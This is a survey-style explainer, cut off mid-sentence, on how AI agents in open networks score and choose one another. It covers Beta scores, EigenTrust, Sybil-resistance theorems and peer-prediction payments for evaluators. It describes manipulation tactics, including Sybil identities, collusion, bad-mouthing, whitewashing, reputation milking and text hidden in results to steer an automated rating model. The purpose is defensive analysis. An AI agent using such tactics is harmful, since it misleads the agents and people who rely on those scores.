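# Reputation and trust among AI agents in open networks: beacon-based selection, federated evaluation and manipulated scores

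## How agents in an open network decide whom to rely on

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that carries out tasks, often by using software tools or calling on other agents. In an open network, any agent can join under a new identity without permission. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, a survey of the field, that the members belong to different owners, run on different platforms and cannot count on a common identity provider, audit mechanism or payment system. An agent that needs help must therefore choose among strangers, often with no way to confirm who they are or what they can do. Reputation systems collect reports on how each agent has behaved and show them to the next agent that has to choose, but those reports also come from strangers.

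### One task, from request to record

*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts agent networks with file-sharing networks, where a node looks up a file under a known identifier. In its example, a user asks an agent to analyse a dataset, write a report on it and draw the figures. This request has no such identifier, so other agents have to read it and judge whether they could do the work. If the requesting agent has the data but lacks the statistical tools, it also cannot easily check an answer, because a proper check would mean repeating the analysis.

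The requester looks for candidates by sending out a job description or reading what other agents have announced about themselves. It picks one, perhaps after negotiating price and access to the data, and later receives a report with figures. Either the requester or a third agent hired for the purpose then scores the work, or several agents score it and the network combines their scores. The score goes into a record that agents with similar jobs consult when choosing whom to hire.

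*Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a working service of this kind. Before using a tool, a data source or another agent, an agent looks up its ratings. Afterwards it submits a rating between 0 (harmful) and 1 (flawless), which has a weight of 1.0 if the agent used the resource directly and 0.5 if it only inspected it. A small language model can produce the rating automatically from an excerpt of the result. Cheats can try to steer the model by hiding text in the result. Cairn's scoring guide therefore assigns 0 to any content that tries to give the reader instructions, which helps only if the model notices the attempt.

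Even an honest record is useful only if the next agent finds the relevant entry. Chard and colleagues tested Cairn's search on 933 ratings of 218 tools and data sources, using the task descriptions in the ratings as queries. The search placed the right entry among its top five results for 65% of queries. The rate was 34% for entries with mostly bad ratings and 72% for the rest, because reports of failure resemble a task description less than reports of success do. The absence of a warning in the search results is therefore only weak evidence that a tool or data source is reliable.

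How much a requester needs to rely on an agent's record depends on the task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind point out in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a requester can check some results itself, such as a formal proof or a program that comes with tests, while open-ended research calls for a trusted agent or expensive oversight. They recommend splitting a task until someone can verify each part. In the example, a script could confirm that the figures match the tables. The suitability of the analyst's statistical method would remain a matter of judgement, so the requester would have to rely on what it knows about the analyst.

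### Reputation, trust and two sources of evidence

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation from trust. Reputation is the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability. Trust is private and depends on the context. They describe it both as the requester's degree of belief that an agent will do the task as intended and as a threshold that the requester sets. These descriptions are compatible if the requester forms a belief, partly from the agent's reputation, and checks whether it meets the threshold for the task. An agent with an excellent reputation for drawing charts may still fall below the threshold when the data are medical records.

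A requester's belief about an agent can draw on first-hand evidence from its own earlier dealings with that agent, or on second-hand evidence reported by other nodes (participants in the network). *A Formal Framework for Modeling Trust and Reputation in Collective Adaptive Systems*, a 2016 paper on networks of this general type, bases local trust on direct experience and distinguishes it from global trust. In its model, each belief applies to a specific service.

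First-hand evidence is hard for others to fake, but in a large network the requester has never dealt with most candidates. According to Chard and colleagues, pooling reports from other agents covers these unfamiliar candidates, allows one report to confirm another, and provides more recent observations than the requester's own. However, a pooled report may not match what happened. A requester that reads "failed" in the record cannot tell whether the agent failed or a rival rated it unfairly.

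### Beacons and federated evaluation

A beacon is a short message that helps agents find each other. A requester can use one to call for candidates, broadcasting what the job needs and waiting for replies. In *Symphony* (2025), by Wang, Chen and colleagues, each recipient answers with its own estimate of how well it fits. A node can also use a beacon to announce its presence and skills before anyone asks. In *Planet as a Brain* (2025), for example, each node periodically publishes an identifier, a list of skills and the time of its latest broadcast.

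The most reliable method for finding candidates depends on how often nodes join and leave the network. Zhang and colleagues simulated networks of 100 and 200 nodes. While every node stayed online, all the methods they compared succeeded on every request, and looking up candidates in a central directory was fast and used few resources. A call sent only to nodes that follow the relevant topic used about a third of the data of a call to the whole network. When nodes dropped out at random, directory entries became outdated. In the larger network, under the heavier dropout setting, the central directory succeeded on 87.5% of requests, while the topic-limited call succeeded on all of them. The simulation did not model whether nodes were honest, only what they were capable of.

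Honesty is the harder problem for both kinds of beacon because candidates describe themselves. *AGTP Presence* (Hood, 2026), a draft specification, requires a cryptographic signature on each announcement, which shows who sent the message but not whether the sender can do the job. The draft also derives an agent's listed capabilities from the software methods it has registered and ignores free-text claims, although an agent can register the right methods and still do poor work. *Agent Discovery in Internet of Agents* (2025) suggests checking declared skills with benchmarks, trial tasks or endorsements from other agents, but anyone using endorsements must still decide which endorsers to trust.

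In federated evaluation, many separate nodes each produce a score using their own data or judgement, and the scores are then combined. The idea comes from machine learning on phones and other personal devices. A developer may want to test how well a model predicts the next word in people's messages, but the messages are private. So the developer sends the model to the phones. Each phone runs it on the text stored there and returns only an error rate, and a server averages the rates, usually giving more weight to phones with more text.

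In an agent network, evaluations can be averaged in much the same way as on the phones, but they draw on private experience instead of private messages. The incentives also differ. The phones run the developer's code, and their owners ordinarily gain nothing from reporting a false error rate, whereas an agent may gain a good deal from giving a competitor a false score.

### The Beta score

The simplest way to turn a record into a number is the Beta reputation score, which Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail introduced in 2002. It treats an agent's chance of success as an unknown quantity between 0 and 1 and begins by regarding every value as equally likely. After some successes and failures, the best estimate of that chance (the mean of what statisticians call a Beta distribution) is

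score = (successes + 1) / (all outcomes + 2).

An agent's score is its number of successes plus one, divided by its number of outcomes plus two, so an agent with no record scores 1/2. An agent with 8 successes and 2 failures scores 9/12, or 0.75. If its owner adds 20 invented successes, the record shows 28 successes in 30 outcomes, and the score rises to 29/32, or 0.91. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but the formula counts reported successes, including those that never happened.

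Cairn uses a refined version that halves the weight of evidence every three days and pulls scores based on little evidence towards 1/2. The size of the pull depends on a confidence figure, *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the quantity of evidence. A single worst-possible rating of a new agent lowers its final score only from 0.5 to 0.458. This protects against one malicious or mistaken rater, but much less against twenty, because invented ratings also raise the confidence figure. If all the ratings are fresh, the 20 invented ratings in the example raise the agent's confidence from 0.77 to 0.91 and its final score from 0.69 to 0.87.

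### Ways to distort a score

In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities so that its ratings appear to come from many independent nodes. The 20 invented successes could come from 20 accounts with a single owner. In collusion, separate nodes coordinate their scores, usually to raise each other's reputations or lower a rival's. Checking their identities will not expose them, because collusion doesn't require false identities.

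Bad-mouthing means giving false low scores. Twenty invented failures would lower the example agent's score from 0.75 to 0.28. Tomašev and colleagues describe a version in which a requester submits a genuine task to a competitor and then falsely reports a failure.

Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one. Under the Beta score, an agent gains from this whenever it has more failures than successes. For example, 2 successes and 8 failures give a score of 0.25, while a new identity starts at 0.5. A system can remove this incentive by starting newcomers at the lowest possible score, but honest newcomers then meet the same distrust as returning cheats. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this drawback in 2001, and Prost (2026) notes it in the literature review of *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*.

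An agent can also build a good record to exploit it. *Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) calls this "reputation milking" and describes a variant where the agent behaves well in many small transactions and then defects on a large one. The attack doesn't require false ratings. An agent with 98 successes and no failures scores 0.99, and after one defection it still scores 0.98, however much the victim lost.

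Chard and colleagues tested a version of Cairn's score against simulated attackers of several of these types. Agents that gave every peer a zero did almost no damage while they were a minority, but as their number approached that of the honest raters, the system misclassified nearly all honest agents. Colluding groups also escaped detection once they were no longer in the minority. The system did better against agents that answered correctly for a while and then turned bad, catching 95% of them within the simulated period. The dependence on an honest majority is troubling for an open network, where a Sybil attacker can create enough fake identities to form a majority.

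In the same simulations, the way requesters chose peers affected how well the system could identify liars. When requesters picked peers at random, the system identified liars almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.00 (F1 combines the share of liars caught with the share of accusations that were right). When requesters refused to deal with any agent below a fixed score and level of confidence, F1 fell to 0.07, because nobody was generating new evidence about the suspects. Requesters who avoid suspects may still receive good work despite the low F1, which measures only detection. But the rule gives newcomers and wrongly accused agents no way to earn a better score.

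### Other grounds for trust

Reputation is one of six grounds for trust that Hu and Rong compare across the protocols agents use to find, instruct and pay each other.

| Ground, in Hu and Rong's terms | What the requester relies on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's description of itself | The agent may overstate its skills |
| Brief | A signed credential, usually from a third party | The issuer may be careless, and the credential may lag behind current behaviour |
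| Proof | Cryptographic evidence about what the agent's software did | High cost; a valid proof can cover a harmful action |
| Stake | A deposit that the agent loses for cheating | Someone must detect the cheating, and the gain from it may exceed the deposit |
| Reputation | Other nodes' reports of past behaviour | Slow to build and open to false reports |
| Constraint | Technical limits on what the agent can do | Tight limits also block useful work, and agents may escape them |

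Existing protocols mix these grounds. Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol relies mostly on the claims each agent makes in its published profile and on whatever limits the deploying company sets. The Agent Payments Protocol, from Google, PayPal and others, adds signed credentials that show what a user has authorised. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes shared registries for identity, reputation and validation on the Ethereum blockchain.

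Hu and Rong conclude that no single basis for trust is enough. They would let an agent read public data on the strength of claims and credentials, but require proofs and substantial deposits before it does anything with serious consequences. In their scheme, reputation may rank the eligible candidates but never replaces the other checks. Their comparison rests on reasoning, without experiments, and leaves much unsettled, as the data-analysis task shows. The requester can limit the damage by removing names from the dataset before handing it over. A proof could establish that a given program ran on the data, but not that the program suited the question. A deposit deters bad work only if someone can recognise it, which the requester could not easily do, so deposits depend on evaluators just as ratings do.

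### Kinds of evidence

Researchers use four kinds of evidence to judge whether such systems withstand manipulation. One kind is theorems about scoring rules and about algorithms such as EigenTrust, which passes trust from node to node starting from a few pre-trusted ones. A theorem covers every attack within its assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried, but it gives no assurance about a network where those assumptions fail, such as one where supposedly independent raters have the same owner.

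In controlled experiments, including simulations, researchers choose which agents are dishonest and know the right answers, so they can change one feature of a system and measure the effect. But the attackers do only what the set-up allows. Prost, who tests a reputation design on synthetic data, therefore presents the results as a check on the design's internal consistency and leaves open whether it works in practice.

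Public registries record how agents and raters behave outside experiments. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), for example, is an empirical study of the agents registered under ERC-8004. Studies like this can measure how many agents have ratings and what share of the ratings comes from a few raters. They can seldom establish which ratings are honest, because the researchers did not see the work being rated and have to infer manipulation from patterns that may have innocent causes.

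Payment records are a partial remedy for manipulated scores, since a payment costs the payer money and a rating may cost nothing. Researchers can add simulated attackers to real payment data and calculate the attack cost, the least an attacker must spend to lift a chosen node to a given rank. The result is only as reliable as the researchers' guess about the cheapest way to cheat. For example, an owner who pays its own agents may get most of the money back.

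## What can be proved about passing trust from node to node

Trust propagation means inferring trust in a stranger from the ratings of nodes one already trusts. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced the best-known method, EigenTrust, for file-sharing networks where malicious nodes answered requests with fake or broken files. EigenTrust uses ratings between nodes in much the same way that PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, uses the links between pages. Many of the theorems in this area cover both methods.

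### How EigenTrust computes a score

Each node first converts its own experience into ratings that add up to 1. For every other node, it subtracts unsatisfactory dealings from satisfactory ones, replaces a negative result with zero and divides by the total across all nodes. If A has a net count of 9 with B and 1 with C, it gives B 0.9 of its trust and C 0.1. This step stops a malicious node from inflating an ally's score by reporting an enormous number. It also loses information, as Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge. A node that cheated A ten times and a node that A never met both receive zero, so A cannot warn others about the cheat.

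A then consults the nodes it has rated. Its second-hand trust in a stranger is the sum of those nodes' ratings of the stranger, each weighted by A's trust in the rater. The next round adds the nodes that those raters trust, and so on. The process can be pictured as a walker moving through the network, choosing each next node with a probability equal to the current node's rating of it. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there in the long run.

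A group of nodes that rate only each other would trap the walker. EigenTrust therefore sends the walker back to a pre-trusted node from time to time, which gives the formula

t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + a·p.

Here t is the list of all nodes' scores, which add up to 1. C is the table of ratings, whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of its trust that node *i* gives to node *j*. The raised T swaps rows and columns, so that Cᵀt adds up what each node receives from the others. The list p holds the starting trust. With five pre-trusted nodes, each has 1/5 and every other node has 0. The number a, between 0 and 1, is the chance that the walker jumps back to a pre-trusted node at any step. Because t appears on both sides of the equation, a computer starts with t = p, calculates the right-hand side, uses the result as the new t and repeats until the scores barely change. In a simulated network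 of 1,000 nodes, this took fewer than ten rounds.

### Two honest nodes and two colluders

Suppose that A gives 0.9 of its trust to B and 0.1 to C, and that B gives all of its trust to A. C and D collude and rate only each other. With a = 0 there are no jumps. If every node starts with a quarter of the trust, A and B together hold 0.5 at first, 0.45 after two rounds and 0.405 after four. Trust that passes from A to C never returns, so A's 0.1 rating of C is enough for the colluders to end up with all the trust.

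Now let a = 0.15 and make A and B the pre-trusted nodes. The scores settle at 40% for A, 38% for B, 12% for C and 10% for D. The colluders still hold about 22%, and a simple balance explains the figure. In each round they lose 15% of their trust to the jumps, and they gain 85% of whatever A sends them. The two amounts must be equal once the scores have settled, so

colluders' total = ((1 − a)/a) × (trust that honest nodes send them) = 5.67 × 0.1 × 0.397 ≈ 0.22.

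In this equation, the colluders' total doesn't depend on how many of them there are. A thousand extra identities would share the same 22%, provided that no honest node rates them and none of them is pre-trusted. Raising a to 0.3 cuts the colluders' total to 11%, but makes scores depend more heavily on who is pre-trusted.

The second proviso matters a lot. If C takes B's place as a pre-trusted node, the colluders' total rises from 22% to 62%. If the jumps land on every node with equal probability, as in the basic form of PageRank, C and D hold 61%, and 98 colluding identities would hold 98%.

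Kamvar and colleagues also simulated the method, adding malicious nodes to 63 good ones until 70% of the network was malicious. When the malicious nodes acted separately, the method cut fake or faulty files to around 10% of downloads, and most of those came from honest mistakes. They assumed in the simulation that the network computes the scores correctly. In the full design, several other nodes compute each node's score and settle disagreements by majority vote. The researchers warn that a collective with over 40% of the nodes could influence the result. They thought such a collective unlikely unless one party ran thousands of identities, which an open network permits.

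### Why no symmetric score is Sybil-proof

D adds no honest endorsement, but it raises C's score. If D did not exist and C rated nobody, EigenTrust would pass C's trust back to A and B, and C would score 4%. The loop with D nearly triples that to 12%. Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, report that a two-node loop of this kind often multiplies a page's PageRank by three or four.

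Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, so the problem extends beyond PageRank. A reputation function takes the graph of ratings and gives each node a score. It is symmetric if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on the nodes' names. A function that favours a list of pre-trusted nodes is not symmetric.

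Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, distinguishes two meanings of "Sybil-proof". Under a value-Sybilproof function, none of an attacker's identities can score higher than the attacker did alone. Under a rank-Sybilproof function, the kind the theorem concerns, none of them can match or overtake a node that previously ranked above the attacker.

To prove this, suppose an attacker M ranks below an honest node V. M creates a fake twin for every node in the network and has the twins rate each other exactly as the originals do. The graph now consists of two identical halves. The ratings give no way to distinguish V from its twin, so a symmetric function must give them the same score. M controls the twin, so it now has an identity that ranks as high as V. The only symmetric functions that resist this attack are those that never rank one node above another, and they are useless for choosing between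 nodes.

Software can easily copy a whole network, and an attacker often needs much less than a full copy. Loiseau gives a stronger version of the theorem, which holds even if the attacker can add only one identity. However, the theorem establishes only that some attack succeeds on some network, not how much the attacker gains. Hopcroft and Sheldon call its standard of resistance very strong, because a function fails if even one node can improve its rank, and they set out to limit the gain instead. Xia and Wang's study of AI agents, *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026), gives the impossibility as the reason the classical defences bound the harm rather than eliminate it.

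### Scores from one node's own standpoint

The copying trick fails if A computes scores for its own use, with all trust starting at A. The copied network includes a copy of A, but trust starts at the real A and can reach the copies only through ratings from real nodes. No real node has rated a copy, so the copy of V scores zero. A list of pre-trusted nodes has the same effect, because the copies of those nodes are not on it.

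A score can be manipulated even if the theorem does not apply to it. The loop between C and D worked even though A and B were pre-trusted. In *Personalized Hitting Time for Informative Trust Mechanisms Despite Sybils*, Liu, Parkes and Seuken (2016) derived the attacker's best strategy under five scoring rules, assuming that honest nodes never rate the Sybils themselves.

| Scoring rule | Best use of Sybils |
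|---|---|
| Average of all ratings | As many as possible, each giving the attacker top marks |
| PageRank | As many as possible, each in a two-way loop with the attacker |
| Hitting time, with walks that can start at any node | As many as possible, each rating only the attacker |
| PageRank from one node's standpoint | One, in a two-way loop |
| Hitting time from one node's standpoint | None |

Hitting time scores a node by the chance that the walker reaches it before the next jump. The walker's path after it arrives no longer affects the score, so a loop back to the node doesn't raise it. In the four-node example, with walks starting at A or B, C's score is 0.22 whether or not D exists. These scores are separate probabilities and don't add up to 1. Hopcroft and Sheldon proved that a node cannot change its own score by changing its ratings of others, and that such changes can never move it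 above a node with at least twice its score.

Under hitting time, Sybils raise an attacker's score only when walks start at them. If a share ρ of all walks starts at the attacker's Sybils, the attacker's score can rise from *x* to at most (1 − ρ)*x* + ρ. For example, if a tenth of walks started at C's Sybils, C's score could rise from 0.22 to at most 0.30. If walks start only at trusted nodes, ρ is zero and the Sybils add nothing, but C keeps its 0.22 because A really did endorse it.

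### The cut argument

These bounds rest on a more general argument. Trust can be pictured as a liquid flowing out from the observer through pipes, where each pipe is a rating and stronger ratings are wider pipes. If a line separates the honest nodes from all of the attacker's identities, trust can cross it to the attacker only through honest nodes' ratings of those identities. If those pipes can carry 3 units, the attacker's identities receive at most 3 in total, however many there are and however highly they rate each other.

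The max-flow rule applies this idea directly, scoring a node by the largest amount that could flow to it from the observer. But it computes each score separately, as if no other node were using the same pipes. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) points out that a hundred Sybils behind a pipe of capacity 1 can therefore each score 1. If every well-scored node can claim a favour, the attacker collects a hundred favours. To limit the total, a system has to divide a fixed amount of trust among all nodes, as EigenTrust does. Advogato, an older trust metric that Prost describes, uses flow from a starting node to limit how many malicious identities the network can accept.

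Under max-flow, an attacker can also lower a rival's score. If the observer can send 1 unit to M and half a unit to V, and M can pass 1 unit on to V, then V scores 1.5 and M scores 1. If M withdraws its rating of V, V drops to 0.5 and M overtakes it. Loiseau therefore classes max-flow as value-Sybilproof but not rank-Sybilproof. Stannat and colleagues say it has both properties because no Sybil can outscore its creator, but this overlooks the possibility of withdrawing a rating. Loiseau's slides list one rule with both properties, PathRank, which ranks nodes by their shortest path from the observer. A node whose shortest path runs through M already ranks below M, so M gains nothing by cutting it off.

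This kind of safety can make scores less useful. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which, when nobody was cheating, max-flow and a shortest-path rule were worse than PageRank at telling good nodes from bad. In *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*, Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) judge ranking functions on resistance to spam and on distortion, the harm a defence does to the ranking, and find that the well-studied functions do badly on at least one.

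Sven Seuken and David Parkes argued in 2011 that an attacker could draw unlimited work from a network without doing any in return if the network's personal scores met three mild conditions: a chain of good reports always earns some trust, unconnected nodes have no effect, and names don't matter. Stannat and colleagues pointed out that the attacker in the proof has already done honest work to earn its first link, and that the conclusion no longer follows once that work is counted. They then proved new impossibility results under stronger conditions.

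### SybilGuard and SybilLimit

SybilGuard (2006) and its successor SybilLimit (2008) apply the cut argument to networks of real acquaintances. They build on the observation that one person can create any number of accounts but can't so easily persuade strangers to vouch for them. Both count attack edges, the links that join an honest node to a fake one.

In SybilGuard, each node sends out a long walk along the links between acquaintances, and a node accepts another if their walks cross. Two long walks among honest nodes will very probably cross, for the same reason that two people in a modest crowd will probably share a birthday. Most honest walks stay among honest nodes because few links, called attack edges, connect honest nodes to fake ones. A fake node's walk can reach the honest nodes only through an attack edge, and the routing rules make all walks that enter through the same edge follow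 the same path from then on. All the fake nodes behind an edge therefore share a small number of paths.

The guarantee limits the number of fakes that an honest node accepts per attack edge. In a network of *n* honest nodes, SybilGuard's limit grows in proportion to √*n* · log *n*, and SybilLimit's in proportion to log *n*. When a network grows from 10,000 to a million nodes, SybilGuard's limit becomes 15 times as large and SybilLimit's 1.5 times as large. In practice, SybilLimit accepts about 10 to 30 fakes per attack edge in a network of a million users, so an attacker who has fooled a hundred people can still bring in about 1,000 to 3,000 fakes.

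As Prost sets out, these limits assume that the honest nodes are well connected to each other and that few attack edges exist. *SoK*, a survey of such defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, traces their close connection with the theory of random walks. A random walk stays in the region where it began when few links lead out of it. But this does not distinguish a cluster of fakes from an honest community with few links to the rest of the network, and newcomers to an agent network could easily form such a community.

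### Free identities and the distrust of newcomers

All these results count links because identities cannot be counted reliably. John Douceur's 2002 paper describing the Sybil attack considered how a node might establish that two identities belong to different parties. The node can set each identity a task that uses up computing power, but an attacker with ten times the minimum resources can then pass as ten parties. If the tests do not all run at the same time, the attacker can reuse the same machine for any number of identities. The node can instead let identities it has already accepted vouch for others, but an attacker with enough accepted identities to meet the required number of vouchers can use them to vouch for any number of new ones. Douceur concluded, in a passage quoted in Nethermind's *The Sybil Attack*, that without a trusted authority to identify participants, or unrealistic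 assumptions about the attacker's resources, fake identities undermine the whole chain of vouchers.

Free identities do harm even when nobody uses more than one at a time. Loiseau's lectures explain this with a repeated game in which players are paired at random each round. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two cheats get nothing. A cheat who meets a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. If everyone can see everyone's record, cooperation is stable as long as players value the next round at least half as much as the present one. If players remember only their own partners, then in a group of 100 they must value the next round at 99.5% of the present one. A shared record therefore makes cooperation much easier to sustain, provided that players can't escape their record by taking a new identity.

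If new identities are free and players trust newcomers, a player can cheat in every round, return each time under a new identity (whitewashing), and collect 2 per round instead of 1. An entry fee greater than the extra 1 from cheating stops this. Without a fee, established players can punish every newcomer in its first round, so that it gets −1 instead of 1. This deters any player who values the next round at least half as much as the present one. But punishing an honest newcomer reduces the pair's combined payoff from 2 to 1. Friedman and Resnick proved that this kind of loss is unavoidable when people can replace their pseudonyms at will.

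Their remedy, as Prost summarises it, is a free pseudonym that its owner can't replace. Standard cryptography can provide this without revealing who the owner is, but someone must still ensure that each owner receives only one, which brings back the authority that Douceur thought necessary. EigenTrust only reduces the problem. New nodes start with a score of zero, and the selection rule reserves a 10% chance for nodes with that score. This lets newcomers prove themselves, but cheats who return under new identities get the same 10%.

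### A threshold for lies

A node can also examine the reports themselves and discard those that look wrong. Mundinger and Le Boudec (2018), in *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars*, studied this defence in networks of wireless devices that forward each other's messages. An honest node estimates how often another device behaves well. It always believes its own observations but accepts a second-hand report only if the report is close enough to its current estimate. In their model, all second-hand reports come from a liar who always claims that the device behaves as badly as possible.

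Let θ be the true rate of good behaviour, *d* the largest gap that the honest node tolerates, *w* the weight it gives to a second-hand report, and *q* the share of its observations that come from the liar. If the node accepted every lie, its estimate would sink to

θ(1 − *q*) / (1 − *q* + *wq*).

Suppose this value is above *d*. As the estimate approaches it from below, it passes *d*, the lies start to fail the test, and the estimate climbs back to the truth. If the value is at or below *d*, the lies can hold the estimate so low that further lies keep passing. The switch between the two cases comes at

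*q* = (θ − *d*) / (θ − *d* + *wd*).

With θ = 0.8, *d* = 0.4 and *w* = 1, the threshold is one half, and doubling *w*, the weight of second-hand reports, lowers it to one third. The formula comes from averaged equations, and simulations of the random process matched it. With 45% lies, the estimate settled near the true value of 0.8 even when it started at zero. With 80% lies, it moved back and forth between 0.8 and a false value of 0.16.

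The threshold is a share of observations, not of nodes, so a single liar who reports often can exceed it. In an open network, an attacker can also exceed it by adding identities that send more reports. A node can protect itself by limiting how many reports it accepts for each dealing of its own, but then it learns little about nodes it has never dealt with, and learning about those nodes was the purpose of asking others. The result also requires θ to be larger than *d*. If the device really does behave badly, the liar can make it look even worse. Mundinger and Le Boudec leave open what happens when liars are subtler, for example when they report middling behaviour that the test accepts.

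### Attack edges and pre-trusted nodes in practice

The mathematics does not establish that attack edges are few. The best evidence that they are comes from networks of people. SybilRank, a later system that passes trust from known honest accounts by short random walks, ran at the social network Tuenti. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it marked as most suspicious there deserved suspension. Yet Prost cites work by Schoenebeck and colleagues in which attacks at the periphery of a network, where honest nodes have few links, defeat methods of this type.

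The assumption looks weaker among AI agents. An acquaintance takes time to make, whereas an agent can earn a good rating by doing one small job properly, and can do thousands of them. Kamvar and colleagues anticipated this tactic in an attack scenario where some nodes supply only good files, then use the trust they earn to raise the scores of accomplices who supply fakes. The cut argument still limits what such a group can gain, but the limit rises with every honest rating the group collects. Building the ratings from payments, as the system Anduin does, is one way to make these links cost money. The theorems also take honest nodes' ratings as given, so they don't ensure that evaluators are careful or truthful.

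How to choose EigenTrust's pre-trusted nodes also remains open. Kamvar and colleagues call the choice important and suggest using very few nodes, such as the network's designers, but leave the method of choosing them to others. Stannat and colleagues hold that EigenTrust is not fully distributed because it relies on such nodes. In *MeritRank*, Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022) conjecture, but do not prove, that the difficulty is permanent and that no reputation system can be generalizable, trustless and Sybil-resistant at once. Their own design accepts that Sybil attacks will happen and limits what attackers gain from them.

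Each agent could avoid the choice by starting from itself, as in the last row of Liu and colleagues' comparison. This suits an agent with a long record of its own dealings. A new agent has rated nobody, so no trust flows from it to anyone, and it must use another party's list of whom to trust until it has some experience.

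## Whether evaluators can be paid to score honestly

Trust propagation passes ratings on, but an evaluator, the node that scores another node's output, may score carelessly or falsely. The requester in the data-analysis example could hire an evaluator, but checking the score would be no easier than checking the analysis itself. If the evaluator earns the same fee whatever it reports, it does the least work by answering "good" without reading the analysis.

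### Paying for a prediction

When the right answer isn't known, a network can pay evaluators whose scores agree with each other. In *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2026) pay evaluators more the closer their scores are to the consensus. But an evaluator with an unusual impression expects others to disagree with it, so it does better by hiding that impression.

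*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, which pays an evaluator for how well its report predicts another evaluator's report. In the paper's example, half of the items are good. Evaluators get a favourable impression of 85% of good items and 45% of bad ones, or 65% of all items. If the first evaluator has a favourable impression, the chance that the second has one too is 71.2%. If the first has an unfavourable impression, that chance is still 53.6%, so an evaluator paid simply for agreeing with the second would earn more on average by reporting "good" anyway.

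Under peer prediction, a central party turns the first evaluator's report into a forecast of the second's. A report of "good" becomes a forecast of 71.2% for "good", and a report of "bad" becomes one of 53.6%. The payment depends on the probability that this forecast gave to what the second evaluator then reported. With 2 points added to keep the amounts positive, which doesn't affect the incentives,

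payment = 2 + ln(forecast probability of the second evaluator's report).

| First evaluator's report | Payment if the second says "good" | Payment if the second says "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" | 1.66 | 0.76 |
| "Bad" | 1.38 | 1.23 |

Suppose the second evaluator is honest and the first has an unfavourable impression. The first earns an average of 0.536 × 1.38 + 0.464 × 1.23 = 1.31 points by reporting "bad" and 1.24 by reporting "good". After a favourable impression, reporting "good" earns more points. Each evaluator therefore does best by being honest when the other is honest, so honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, a situation where nobody gains by changing strategy alone.

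The central party has to know the percentages, which Miller and colleagues would estimate from past ratings. They also assume that the evaluators' impressions are independent once the item's quality is fixed, and that evaluators care only about the payment. To counter a bribe, they suggest multiplying all payments until the gain from honesty exceeds it, which can be expensive. In the example, honesty after an unfavourable impression is worth only 0.07 points more than lying, so beating a $1 bribe takes about $14.50 per point. Even with the lowest payment cut to zero, an honest evaluator would then cost about $9 per score.

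### When everyone says "good"

If the second evaluator always says "good", the first earns 1.66 for "good" and 1.38 for "bad", whatever it saw. So both always saying "good" is also an equilibrium, and each earns 1.66 without reading anything, compared with an average of 1.37 for honesty. Always saying "bad" is a third equilibrium, but it pays only 1.23. Two colluders can agree on "good" in advance, and a single owner running both evaluators doesn't need to send a message. Commit-reveal, where evaluators submit sealed scores before anyone opens them, prevents copying but not prior agreement.

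A better payment formula would not help. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings for the case where two evaluators each give the same item one of two possible scores. The proof shows that if a payment rule collects only their scores and makes honesty an equilibrium, there is also an equilibrium in which the evaluators ignore the item and earn more.

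Honest evaluators also lose money when the system pairs them with colluders. *FaRM* (Moti, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2019) avoids this dependence on pairing by paying evaluators according to how many of them filed the same report. This favours whichever side files more reports, so *FaRM* adds a score for the likelihood of collusion between evaluators who are physically near each other. That score may be less useful in an open network, where agents can collude from anywhere.

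### Agreement across several tasks

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) uses several tasks to ensure that evaluators gain nothing by agreeing without examining the outputs. In the simplest version, evaluators A and B both score output 1, A alone scores output 2, and B alone scores output 3. They earn a point if they agree on output 1, and lose a point if A's score for output 2 matches B's score for output 3. The second comparison measures how often their scores would match even if they weren't evaluating the same output.

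Two evaluators that always say "good" gain a point and lose it again, so they earn nothing. Evaluators that toss coins also earn nothing on average. With the percentages from the earlier example, honest evaluators agree 62.5% of the time on shared outputs and 54.5% of the time on different ones, so they earn 0.08 points on average. Dasgupta and Ghosh proved that evaluators earn no more in any other equilibrium than in the one where they all make full effort and report honestly.

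The reward for effort shrinks when most outputs have the same quality. If two paired evaluators are each right 90% of the time, each earns 0.32 points per output when half the outputs are good, but only 0.06 when 95% are. A network full of competent agents would have to raise the payments considerably to make careful reading worthwhile.

The original rule covers only two possible scores. On a five-point scale, if one evaluator would give an output 1, its peer may well give it 2, and both can earn more by agreeing to report 1 whenever their honest score is 1 or 2. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 grades that students on online courses had given each other. They found that the condition that rules out this collusion held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more.

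Their solution, Correlated Agreement, changes what counts as a match. For each pair of scores *i* and *j*, it calculates

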